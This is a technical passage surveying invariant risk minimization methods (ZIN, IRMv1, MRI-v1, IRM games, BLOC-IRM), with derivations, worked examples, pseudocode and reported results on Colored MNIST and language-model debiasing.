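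A more basic objection to both approaches is that pooled data alone cannot reveal which features are invariant, as *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves. Its example has a binary label and two binary features. In one world, $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while $X_2$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In a second world, $X_2$ agrees 85% of the time in both, while $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. After pooling equal amounts of data from each environment, the two worlds have identical distributions. In both, for instance, the two features agree with the label in 63.75% of cases and neither does in 3.75%. An algorithm given only the pooled data must give the same answer for both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one. Lin and colleagues show that a similar counterpart exists for data of this general kind.

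They turned the two worlds into image datasets, with digit shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$, and reversed the spurious relation at test time. The table gives the test accuracy.

| Method | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| ERM on the invariant feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

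Environment inference led to a classifier based on shape in both datasets. The reference model relies mainly on colour, the stronger predictor in the pooled data, so the search finds a partition that makes colour look unreliable. Favouring shape corrects the reference model's error in the first dataset but is a serious mistake in the second. The method's success on Colored MNIST therefore depends on the assumption that ERM picks up the spurious feature, which the data cannot confirm.

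Lin and colleagues propose to use extra information $Z$ about each example, such as its date or location. A function $\rho$ assigns examples to $K$ environments on the basis of $Z$ alone, and training solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\; R(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w\circ\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w_k\circ\Phi)\right].$$

The bracketed term is the amount by which a classifier tailored to environment $k$ outperforms the shared one. The opponent chooses the partition to make this gap large, but it can no longer assign examples to environments arbitrarily.

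This works when $Z$ meets two conditions. No partition based on $Z$ can improve the prediction of the label from the invariant features, and for every spurious feature, some partition must improve the prediction of the label from that feature. Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient for selecting the right features and, under slightly different background assumptions, necessary. Partitions based on the label, or on individual examples as in environment inference, violate the first condition for the same reason that splitting Example 1 on $X_2$ did. $Z$ therefore cannot be a direct cause or a direct effect of the label.

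In a simulation where the spurious relation changed over time, the method with time as $Z$ had a worst test accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for environment inference. In a task of detecting smiles in photographs, where smiling was spuriously correlated with gender, worst-case accuracy rose from 47.6% with one annotated attribute as $Z$ to 67.3% with seven, still below the 75.0% of IRM with gender labels. On satellite images of land cover, accuracy on a new continent was 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to climate itself helping to predict land cover. Their proofs cover feature selection and linear representations, so the nonlinear case remains open here too.

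## Turning the goal into a loss that can be trained

The IRM problem is hard to solve even with good environments. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which lowers a single smooth loss by changing the parameters in small steps. The two-level IRM problem does not have that form. Lopez-Paz (2026) writes in *Against All Likelihood* that the problem's difficulty led to approximations such as IRMv1. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, still describes IRMv1 as the relaxation that researchers typically use.

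### From a constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues begin by moving the constraint into the loss:

$$L(\Phi, w) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w,\Phi,e).$$

The function $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier in environment $e$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much this distance matters relative to accuracy. $\mathbb{D}$ must vary smoothly with $\Phi$ and $w$ so that the loss can be minimised by gradient descent.

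For squared loss and a linear classifier, the best classifier in each environment has a formula, the usual one for least squares:

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e].$$

The obvious penalty is then the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$. To see why it fails, take Example 1 with the two features $\Phi = (X_1, cX_2)$ and the classifier $w = (1,0)$. The prediction is $X_1$ whatever the value of $c$, and $c$ only controls how much of $X_2$ remains in the representation. At $c=0$ the representation is the one IRM should find, and the distance is zero. For any other $c$, the best classifier has the coefficients $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(c(\sigma^2+1))$, so the squared distance is

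$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right)^2\left(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

This grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero but is zero at $c=0$. Gradient descent would therefore increase $c$, moving away from the solution. (The paper says that the distance also tends to zero for very large $c$. The formula instead gives a limit of 0.83 when $\sigma^2=10$, but gradient descent would move away from the solution in either case.) Heavily regularising the least-squares problem does not fix this.

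The jump occurs because a classifier can multiply a faint feature by a large number. A copy of $X_2$ shrunk to a hundredth of its size carries as much information as $X_2$. The same jump would appear if $\mathbb{D}$ were the amount by which the risk of $w$ exceeds that of the best classifier. With $\sigma^2=10$, this excess is 9.1 for every non-zero $c$ and 0 at $c=0$.

Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the matrix inverse by going back to the normal equations, the linear equations that the best classifier satisfies, and measuring how badly $w$ violates them:

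$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}(w,\Phi,e) = \left\|\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e]\right\|^2.$$

This penalty is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal, and it is a polynomial in $\Phi$ and $w$. In the example it equals $c^2\sigma^4$, which falls smoothly to zero as $c$ does. The table compares the two penalties at $\sigma^2=10$.

| $c$ | Squared distance | Violation of the normal equations |
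|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

### Why the classifier has to be fixed

The new penalty is smooth because a faint feature contributes little to it, but this also creates a loophole. Multiplying the representation by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing the classifier by the same number leaves the predictions and the risk unchanged but multiplies $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}$ by $\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the penalty falls to a ten-thousandth of its value, so training could keep the ERM predictor and make its penalty arbitrarily small.

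The remedy is to fix $w$ at a non-zero value and train only $\Phi$. This loses no predictors, because changing the representation can undo any invertible change to the classifier. We can choose $w = (1,0,\dots,0)$, which uses only the first feature. The representation then needs only one output, the prediction itself, which the classifier multiplies by 1.

It seems odd that such a trivial classifier could test for invariance. For linear predictors, a theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues explains why it can. Suppose the risks are convex and differentiable. A coefficient vector $v$ can then be split into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

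$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad\text{for all } e.$$

The left-hand side is the derivative of the risk as all predictions are scaled by a common factor. A linear predictor is therefore invariant for some representation exactly when rescaling it would not lower the risk in any environment. If that holds, the gradients are all perpendicular to $v$, so a representation can discard the gradient directions and keep $v$. With this representation, changing the classifier cannot lower the risk in any environment.

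For squared loss, the derivative with respect to the scale factor is twice the violation of the normal equations. The derivative refers only to the risk, so it also makes sense for cross-entropy and other convex losses. That gives the final form:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2. \tag{IRMv1}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model, and $w$ is a dummy variable used only so that the program can differentiate with respect to it. If the model has several outputs, the same $w$ multiplies them all. The game formulations of IRM instead train a separate classifier for each environment.

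### The penalty on Example 1

For a predictor $f = aX_1 + bX_2$ in Example 1, the derivative is $2\,\mathbb{E}[f(f-Y)]$. Putting in the variances and covariances, it vanishes when

$$\sigma^2(a^2+2b^2+2ab-a-2b)+b^2=0.$$

Each value of $\sigma^2$ gives an ellipse in the plane of $a$ and $b$. The ellipse for $\sigma^2=10$ passes through every least-squares solution for that environment: $(1,0)$ from $X_1$ alone, $(0, 20/21)$ from $X_2$ alone, $(1/11, 10/11)$ from both, and $(0,0)$ from neither. Subtracting the equation for $\sigma^2=10$ from the one for $\sigma^2=20$ shows that the bracket must be zero, so $b$ must be zero too, which leaves $a^2=a$. The two ellipses therefore meet only at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, the same empty and causal predictors that met the original constraint, and the risk term is again lower for the causal one.

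The predictor $f = \tfrac{20}{21}X_2$ shows how the penalty rejects a spurious feature. Its scale is optimal in the first environment, so its penalty there is 0. In the second environment, the best coefficient on $X_2$ is $40/41$, so the derivative is about −1.8 and its square is about 3.3.

A finite $\lambda$ only approximates this result, and in Example 1 the approximation improves slowly as $\lambda$ grows. The ellipses touch at $(1,0)$ without crossing, so a rule can include a small amount of $X_2$ and stay close to both. If $a$ is adjusted to match, the total penalty is only about $0.8b^4$, while the risk falls in proportion to $b$. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, minimising the loss gives roughly $0.92X_1+0.23X_2$. In the environment with $\sigma^2=10$ and a reversed effect, this rule has an error of about 16, compared with 10 for the causal rule and 74 for ERM. Even with $\lambda$ at a million,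 the weight on $X_2$ is still about 0.03. The paper's sample program weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the risk.

The penalty is also weak near the empty predictor. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses a model whose coefficient $\beta$ is the product of two trained weights, as in a small two-layer network. For an environment in which the feature has predictive strength $c_e$ and the risk has curvature $q_e$, the penalty is $(-c_e\beta+q_e\beta^2)^2$. Near zero, this penalty is fourth order in the weights, whereas the change in risk is second order. A network that starts from small weights will therefore first learn any features that lower the risk, including spurious ones, which the penalty must then remove.

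### Estimating the penalty from samples

Training estimates each derivative from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. On average, the square of that estimate exceeds the true square by the variance of the estimate. In Example 1 this error is large enough to reverse the ranking of the causal and ERM predictors. With batches of 100, the squared estimate for the causal predictor averages 4 in the first environment and 16 in the second, though its true penalty is zero in both. For the ERM predictor, the two averages add up to about 2.9.

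Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the derivatives from two independent mini-batches. The noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the expected product is the square of the true derivative. In outline, training runs as follows:

```
repeat:
    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw two independent mini-batches A and B from e
        gA = d/dw of the mean loss of w * f(x) on A, at w = 1
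        gB = d/dw of the mean loss of w * f(x) on B, at w = 1
        total = total + mean loss on A and B + lambda * gA * gB
    change the parameters of f to reduce total    (w stays at 1)
```

The product can be negative in a single step, and the last line has to differentiate through $g_A$ and $g_B$, which are derivatives themselves.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) squares each example's gradient before averaging, by design. The result is an ordinary expectation, which is easier to combine linearly across environments, but it also includes the variance of the gradients. For the causal predictor in Example 1, this expectation is 400 in one environment and 1,600 in the other, while for the empty predictor it is zero. This variant therefore measures noise as well as lack of invariance, so it is not simply a more convenient form of IRMv1.

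### The first experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on an enlarged version of Example 1, with ten causes and ten effects of the label. The eight variants differed in whether the causes and effects were mixed before the model received them, whether there was a hidden common cause, and whether the changing noise affected $Y$ or $X_2$. Each used three training environments with 1,000 samples. IRMv1 estimated the coefficients more accurately than both ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight variants, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most variables, including the real causes.

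The second test, Colored MNIST, has become the standard example in this field. MNIST is a collection of grey images of handwritten digits. The experiment turns it into a two-class problem in three steps:

1. Each image gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. A random 25% of the labels are flipped. The results are the final labels, which the model has to predict.
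3. The image is coloured red for label 1 and green for label 0, except that the colour is reversed in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

Because of the label noise, the best possible classifier based on shape is right 75% of the time in every environment. A classifier based on colour alone is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, so colour is the better predictor in both, as $X_2$ is in Example 1. In the test environment, the colour classifier is right 10% of the time. The table shows accuracy in the training and test environments, averaged over ten runs.

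| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

IRMv1's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test environment. The greyscale model, which cannot use colour, scored only 6 points higher than IRMv1 in the test environment. Colour alone gives 85% accuracy on the pooled training data, and ERM scored above that, so it must also have memorised some of the noisy labels.

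The IRMv1 model was not perfectly invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the frequency of label 1 against the model's output, separately for each environment. The curves were closer together than those of ERM but separated at extreme outputs, which they attributed to the small number of examples there. They also found that a linear classifier could not always describe the curves. A method that matches the features within each class could in principle do equally well on this test, because the digits and the balance of labels are the same in all three environments.

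Seven years later, Lopez-Paz says there is limited empirical evidence that IRM is better than ERM. Part of the reason may be that IRMv1 leaves out some of the original definition.

### What one derivative per environment can miss

The original IRM constraint applies at every feature value, but IRMv1 requires only that one average per environment be zero, so errors at different feature values can cancel. Arjovsky and colleagues knew this and asked whether a predictor that is not invariant could still have both a low penalty and low risk.

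Kamath, Tangella, Sutherland and Srebro (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that such predictors exist even in very small problems. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and colour. Let the label $Y$, the shape $X_1$ and the colour $X_2$ each be −1 or +1, with both labels equally common. Suppose shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment, and colour disagrees in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other.

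Under squared loss, the penalty on $f = aX_1+bX_2$ vanishes when

$$a^2+b^2+1.6\,r\,ab-0.8a-rb=0,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between colour and label, 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $b(1.6a-1)=0$. One possibility is $b=0$, which gives the invariant predictor $0.8X_1$ and the empty one. The other is $a=0.625$, in which case $r$ cancels from the equation and $b$ is 0.331 or −0.331.

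So $0.625X_1+0.331X_2$ has no penalty, even though it depends on colour. The next table gives its mean squared error, including in a test environment where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

| Predictor | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8X_1$, invariant | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| $0.625X_1+0.331X_2$, zero penalty | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| $0.692X_1+0.246X_2$, ERM | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

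IRMv1 selects the predictor in the second row because it has the lowest training risk of all predictors with zero penalty. This predictor has a higher test error than ERM. Adding more environments of the same kind would not help, since the penalty is zero however reliable colour is. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that such coincidences have measure zero among all possible covariances, but they arise routinely when variables take only the values −1 and +1, because the mean square of such variables is always the same.

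The original definition of IRM excludes this predictor. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, so no single unrestricted classifier is optimal in both. The example therefore shows a flaw in IRMv1 but not in the IRM principle. Under squared loss, the extra solutions exist only if shape is wrong in less than 14.6% of cases. Colored MNIST, the best-known success of IRMv1, has 25% noise, which is above this threshold.

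Kamath and colleagues also raise two problems that would remain even if the penalty were exact. First, several predictors may be invariant, and the one with the lowest training risk need not be the best in a new environment. Second, two finite samples almost never show exactly the same label frequencies, so an exact test of invariance on the data could reject a feature whose relation to the label is stable.

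### A reciprocal condition

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, attribute the problem to IRM's formulation. The definition compares each environment with a common standard rather than directly with the other environments. For squared loss, the standard is that the average label among cases with output $o$ must equal $o$. If every environment meets it at every output, they must all agree on this average.

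IRMv1 keeps only a weighted average of these requirements, $\mathbb{E}_e[oY]=\mathbb{E}_e[o^2]$. The right-hand side now depends on the distribution of outputs, which varies between environments, so the condition no longer holds every environment to the same standard. In the two-bit example, both sides equal 0.70 in the first environment and 0.67 in the second, so both environments satisfy the condition even though their values differ. Huh and Baidya extend the argument to classifiers built from mixtures of nonlinear functions, so a somewhat richer classifier would have the same weakness.

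Their alternative reverses the roles of label and output. It requires the average output for a given label, $\mathbb{E}_e[o \mid Y]$, to be the same in all environments. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{e}[oY]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[oY]$$

for every pair of environments. This compares environments directly even after the simplification. For a linear model with squared loss it is also a linear constraint on the coefficients, so the problem is convex and has no misleading local solutions. In the two-bit example it becomes $0.6b=0.5b$, which forces $b$ to zero. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features from a linear predictor if there are more environments than spurious features and the relations between those features and the label vary enough.

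They tested it on Colored MNIST and on a regression task with images of two overlaid wave patterns. The coarse pattern's orientation predicts the target equally well in every environment. The fine pattern's orientation predicts it better than the coarse one's in training, but not at all in the test. They imposed each constraint both as an ordinary penalty and with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a term that builds up as long as the violation persists, so it does not need a huge penalty weight.

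| Method | Wave patterns, test risk | Colored MNIST, test risk | Colored MNIST, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.37 | 1.44 | 10% |
| IRMv1, penalty | 1.00 | 0.69 | 23% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.62 | 0.69 | 66% |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 0.54 | 0.66 | 63% |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.46 | 0.64 | 65% |
| ERM without the spurious correlation | 0.46 | 0.58 | 74% |

With the ordinary penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to the empty predictor, whose risk is 1.00 on the first task and 0.69 on the second. Changing only the optimisation method raised IRMv1's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 23% to 66%, slightly above MRI-v1's. Much of its failure here therefore came from not minimising the loss, rather than from the formulation itself.

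The advantage of MRI-v1 is clearer in the risk than in the accuracy. Huh and Baidya explain this with the two-bit version of the task. As long as shape has a larger weight than colour, the sign of the prediction follows shape, so the accuracy is the same in every environment. The faulty predictor $0.625X_1+0.331X_2$, for example, is right 90% of the time even in the test environment where its squared error doubles. This failure would not harm a user who needs only the answer, but it matters to anyone who relies on the predicted probabilities.

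In Example 1, the two IRMv1 equations together exclude every predictor that uses $X_2$, even though $\mathbb{E}_e[oY]$, the quantity that MRI-v1 equalises, is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other for the causal predictor. Equations can therefore jointly single out the right predictor even if none of them expresses invariance on its own. For this reason, Huh and Baidya's conclusion that no meaningful form of invariance holds for IRM once the classifiers are restricted is too strong as a description of what IRMv1 can learn.

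Huh and Baidya acknowledge that the reciprocal condition requires the label and the invariant features each to have the same distribution in every environment. Example 1 violates this, since the variance of $Y$ is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. For $f=aX_1+bX_2$, MRI-v1 requires $\sigma^2(a+2b)$ to be equal at both noise levels, which means $a=-2b$. Every such predictor is uncorrelated with $Y$, so the best of them is $f=0$, and MRI-v1 discards the causal feature that IRMv1 finds.

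## Setting the environments against each other in a game

IRMv1 and MRI-v1 both train one predictor and use a penalty or constraint to make it invariant. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, instead give each training environment its own classifier and look for a state in which no environment can gain by changing only its own classifier. The method has no penalty weight to tune and allows nonlinear classifiers, which Arjovsky and colleagues had left for future work.

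### The ensemble game

Suppose $n$ environments share a representation $\Phi$, and environment $e$ controls a classifier $w^e$. The model predicts with the average of all the classifiers,

$$w^{\mathrm{av}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q} w^q.$$

The model averages the classifiers' outputs. In a two-class problem, each classifier gives each class a score, and the model averages these scores before converting them to probabilities. Each environment uses this shared prediction to compute the risk on its own data, but can change only its own classifier.

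A Nash equilibrium is a set of classifiers for which no environment can lower its risk by changing its own classifier while the others stay as they are:

$$R^e\!\left(\tfrac1n\Big[w^e+\sum_{q\ne e}w^q\Big]\circ\Phi\right)\le R^e\!\left(\tfrac1n\Big[v+\sum_{q\ne e}w^q\Big]\circ\Phi\right)\quad\text{for every classifier } v \text{ and every } e.$$

Ahuja and colleagues then choose, among all representations and their equilibria, the combination with the lowest total training risk.

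In Example 1, let the representation be $X_1$ alone, so that each classifier is a single multiplier. The best average is 1 in both environments, so the multipliers 1 and 1 form an equilibrium, as do 3 and −1. The multipliers 1 and 0 do not, because their average is 0.5 and either environment could lower its risk by raising its multiplier. If the representation is $X_2$ alone, the best average is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. No average is best in both, so at least one environment can always lower its risk by changing its multiplier, and there is no equilibrium.

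The environments are only partly opponents, because the same change can lower the risk in both. In Example 1 with $X_1$ as the representation, moving the average from 0 to 1 lowers the risk from 20 to 10 in the first environment and from 40 to 20 in the second. Even with $X_2$, changing the average lowers one risk and raises the other only while the average lies between 0.952 and 0.976. A generative adversarial network, by contrast, is in its standard form a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. It trains one network to produce fake data and another to tell the fakes from real data.

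### Why equilibria and invariant predictors coincide

The main theorem of Ahuja and colleagues is that this game has the same solutions as the IRM constraint. Its one assumption is what they call affine closure, which means that adding two classifiers in the permitted class, or multiplying one by any number, gives another classifier in the class. Linear classifiers have this property.

1. Fix $\Phi$, and let $S$ be the sum of the classifiers that belong to the other environments. If environment $e$ chooses $v$, the average is $(v+S)/n$.
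2. Take any classifier $u$ in the class. The choice $v = nu - S$ makes the average exactly $u$, and by affine closure $v$ is in the class too. Environment $e$ can therefore move the average to any classifier in the class, whatever the others have chosen.
3. It follows that $e$ has no way to lower its risk exactly when the current average is already the best classifier in the class for $e$.
4. In an equilibrium this is true of every environment at once, which is the definition of an invariant predictor.

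Conversely, if $w\circ\Phi$ is an invariant predictor, any $n$ classifiers whose average is $w$ form an equilibrium, because by step 3 no environment can improve on the average. The simplest choice is to give every environment $w$ itself.

Each invariant predictor therefore corresponds to many equilibria, and the separate classifiers mean little on their own. With $X_1$ as the representation, for example, classifiers of 101 and −99 are as good as 1 and 1, because both pairs average to 1.

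Because the two sets of solutions are identical, the guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models carries over to the game. So do the weaknesses of the IRM principle. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a combination of spurious features can still pass as invariant when there are too few environments, and it is then also an equilibrium. The game avoids one fault of IRMv1. In the two-bit problem of Kamath and colleagues, IRMv1 accepts a predictor that uses colour because it tests only the scale of the output. That predictor is not an equilibrium if the game allows any function as a classifier, because the best prediction when shape and colour conflict differs between environments. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) likewise describes the game as an attempt to get closer to the original IRM problem by removing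 the restriction to linear classifiers.

### Bounded weights and finite networks

Affine closure fails if the weights are bounded, because the classifier $nu-S$ in step 2 may then lie outside the permitted range. In Example 1, with $X_2$ as the representation and each multiplier restricted to between −2 and 2, the multipliers −0.095 and 2 form an equilibrium. Their average is 0.952, the best value for the first environment. The second environment would need a multiplier of 2.05, above the limit, to reach its own best value, so the equilibrium predictor is not invariant.

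For linear classifiers with a convex loss, Ahuja and colleagues prove that the game has at least one equilibrium when the weights are restricted to a closed, bounded and convex set. If every environment's equilibrium weights lie strictly inside the limits, their average is an invariant predictor among all linear models. If the equilibrium is at the limit, as in the example, the average is not guaranteed to be invariant.

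Neural networks are a less clear case. Ahuja and colleagues argue that networks of arbitrary depth can approximate any sum or multiple as closely as needed, which is enough for the proof if small changes in the output cause only small changes in the loss. This argument does not cover networks of a fixed size. For example, the exact sum of two networks with 390 units per layer will generally need more than 390 units per layer. Their experiments used fixed-size networks with a penalty on large weights, so the theorem motivates the method there but does not guarantee the result.

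### The training algorithm and its two versions

Ahuja and colleagues look for an equilibrium with best response dynamics, a procedure in which the players take turns to choose their best move against the others' current choices. Their program replaces each full best response with a single gradient step on a mini-batch:

```
repeat:
    V-IRM only: change phi to reduce the sum of all the environments' risks
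    for each environment e in turn:
        take a mini-batch from e
        predict with the average of all n classifiers on top of phi
        change only e's classifier, to reduce the loss on this mini-batch
until the stopping rule applies
```

In V-IRM (V for variable), the model learns the representation along with the classifiers. F-IRM fixes the representation in advance, usually as the identity, so each classifier receives the raw input. No known method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a game of this kind. Training accuracy oscillated, and Ahuja and colleagues stopped each run at a point where it was low.

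F-IRM seems to give up the part of IRM that removes spurious features. A second theorem is meant to justify this. It assumes that every permitted representation is invertible, differentiable and Lipschitz continuous (it can stretch distances only by a bounded factor), that the classifiers may be any functions in the very broad class $L^p$, and that at least one invariant predictor exists. Under these assumptions, the identity representation gives the same invariant predictors as all the permitted representations together. This is because a classifier can undo an invertible $\Phi$, so any function of the raw input is also a function of $\Phi(X)$.

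The invertibility condition excludes the case IRM was designed for. An invertible representation keeps all the information in the input, including the spurious features, whereas the representation that solves Example 1 discards $X_2$. With the identity representation, the best linear classifier in each environment is that environment's regression on both features. The two regressions differ, so there is no invariant predictor and no equilibrium. Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020), in *Linear Regression Games*, later proved that a two-environment regression game on the raw features has an equilibrium only if the environments' least-squares solutions agree.

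The appendix to the original paper nevertheless argues that the identity is enough to recover a predictor based on the causes of $Y$. The argument treats the noise in $Y$ as unrelated to every input, but the stated model makes it independent only of the causes. In Example 1, $X_2$ contains that noise, so the regression on both features has an error of 0.91 in the first environment, where the argument would make 10 the lowest possible error.

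Training by gradient steps creates another gap between theory and practice. Suppose the representation is fixed, the classifiers are linear, and each environment updates its classifier with small, equal steps of plain gradient descent. Each turn then moves the average slightly down the gradient of one environment's risk, so a full round moves it down the gradient of the total risk, as in ERM. In Example 1 the average would approach the ERM weights of 1/16 and 15/16, while the two separate classifiers kept moving further apart. The published experiments used neural networks and the Adam optimiser, which rescales the steps of each classifier, so they need not behave this way.

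### Four image experiments

Ahuja and colleagues tested both versions on Colored MNIST and three datasets built in the same way. The task in Colored Fashion MNIST is to distinguish clothing from footwear, and in Colored Desprites, circles from squares. Structured Noise Fashion MNIST replaces colour with a small patch in one of two corners. The label noise and the reliability of the spurious feature are the same in all four. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, as the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

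| Dataset | ERM | F-IRM | V-IRM | IRMv1 | ERM without the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 71.4 ± 0.7 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 74.7 ± 0.5 |
| Colored Desprites | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 67.0 ± 0.7 |
| Structured Noise | 20.1 ± 8.1 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 74.7 ± 0.5 |

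Both versions of the game did far better than ERM. Compared with IRMv1, they had a smaller spread on every dataset but a clearly higher mean only on Colored Fashion MNIST. A small spread is little advantage when the mean is close to chance, as it is for V-IRM on Colored MNIST and for all three invariance methods on Colored Desprites. Footwear is the smaller class in the two fashion datasets, so always answering "clothing" would score about 60%, and the game's 62% on Structured Noise is barely better than that.

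The training accuracies on that dataset are also evidence that the classifiers were not invariant. An invariant classifier should be about equally accurate in training and test, since the label noise and the mix of items stay the same. F-IRM scored 51.5% in training and 62.0% in the test, V-IRM 47.7% and 61.5%, and IRMv1 52.6% and 63.9%. A model that improves when the patch's meaning is reversed has probably learned to use the patch backwards.

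The 62.8% for IRMv1 on Colored MNIST comes from a rerun by Ahuja and colleagues, about four points below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported. The rerun used mini-batches of 256 for 500 steps and switched on the penalty after 190 steps. F-IRM is three points behind the rerun and seven behind the original figure. ERM and the greyscale model also scored lower than in the original paper, so the difference may come from the general set-up and not only from how IRMv1 was run.

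A later comparison found little difference between the methods under good training conditions. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy on Colored MNIST over 19 test environments that differed in how reliably colour predicted the label. When each step used the whole training set, the game averaged 65.7%, with 8.8 points between its best and worst environments, compared with 67.1% and 3.4 points for IRMv1. With batches of 1,024, the game averaged 67.7% with a gap of 1.7 points, and IRMv1 averaged 68.3% with a gap of 2.0. On three more realistic image datasets, the game was slightly less accurate than ERM. On PACS, where the environments are styles of picture, it reached 68.1% and ERM reached 70.0%.

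Zhang and colleagues also object that the game produces an ensemble, when the aim of IRM is a single invariant classifier. At an exact equilibrium this matters little, since the average is itself a classifier and is optimal in every environment. The objection is stronger away from equilibrium, where the average isn't guaranteed to suit any of the environments. Their alternative, BLOC-IRM, fits each environment's classifier separately, averages the weights into one classifier, and trains the representation with a penalty on that classifier's gradient in each environment. It scored 70.3% on PACS and was also more accurate than the game on the other two realistic datasets. But it brings back the penalty weight, and the classifiers no longer respond to one another.

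### Language models

Text comes from many sources, so it is a natural candidate for invariant learning. *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) applied the game to DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two small pretrained models that fill in hidden words. The body of the network is the representation. Each environment has its own head, the final layer that scores every word in the vocabulary, and the model averages the heads' scores. The environments take turns supplying a batch of text, which updates the body and that environment's head. V-IRM updates the representation only periodically, but Peyrard and colleagues found training more stable when the body was updated at every turn.

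The experiments compare the method with ordinary training and with two partial versions. One gives each environment its own head but does not average the heads. The other averages the heads but updates all of them on every batch, so it keeps the game's architecture but removes the competition between environments.

In the first experiment, one environment contained 60,000 clean Wikipedia articles and the other contained 60,000 articles with their HTML code. The test measured perplexity on clean text, and perplexity is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the hidden words. RoBERTa reached 3.93 with ordinary training, 3.79 with averaged heads and 3.66 with the game. For DistilBERT the figures were 4.71, 4.66 and 4.43. The competitive updates accounted for about half of RoBERTa's improvement and most of DistilBERT's.

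The second experiment tried to remove a gender bias. One environment kept the original text, and the other swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she". Peyrard and colleagues then hid the gendered words in test sentences and measured how unequally the model scored the two alternatives:

$$B = 1 - H_2\!\left(\frac{s_f}{s_f+s_m}\right),$$

where $s_f$ and $s_m$ are the scores of the female and male words and $H_2$ is the binary entropy, which equals 1 for an even split. The bias $B$ is 0 if the model has no preference and 1 if it always gives one word all the weight.

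Ordinary training can cancel the bias when the two environments are the same size. Unequal sizes make the test harder, and the table shows the bias when the swapped environment was a quarter the size of the original.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Averaged heads, all updated | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.39 | 0.372 | 0.322 | 0.309 |
| RoBERTa | 0.46 | 0.317 | 0.291 | 0.290 |

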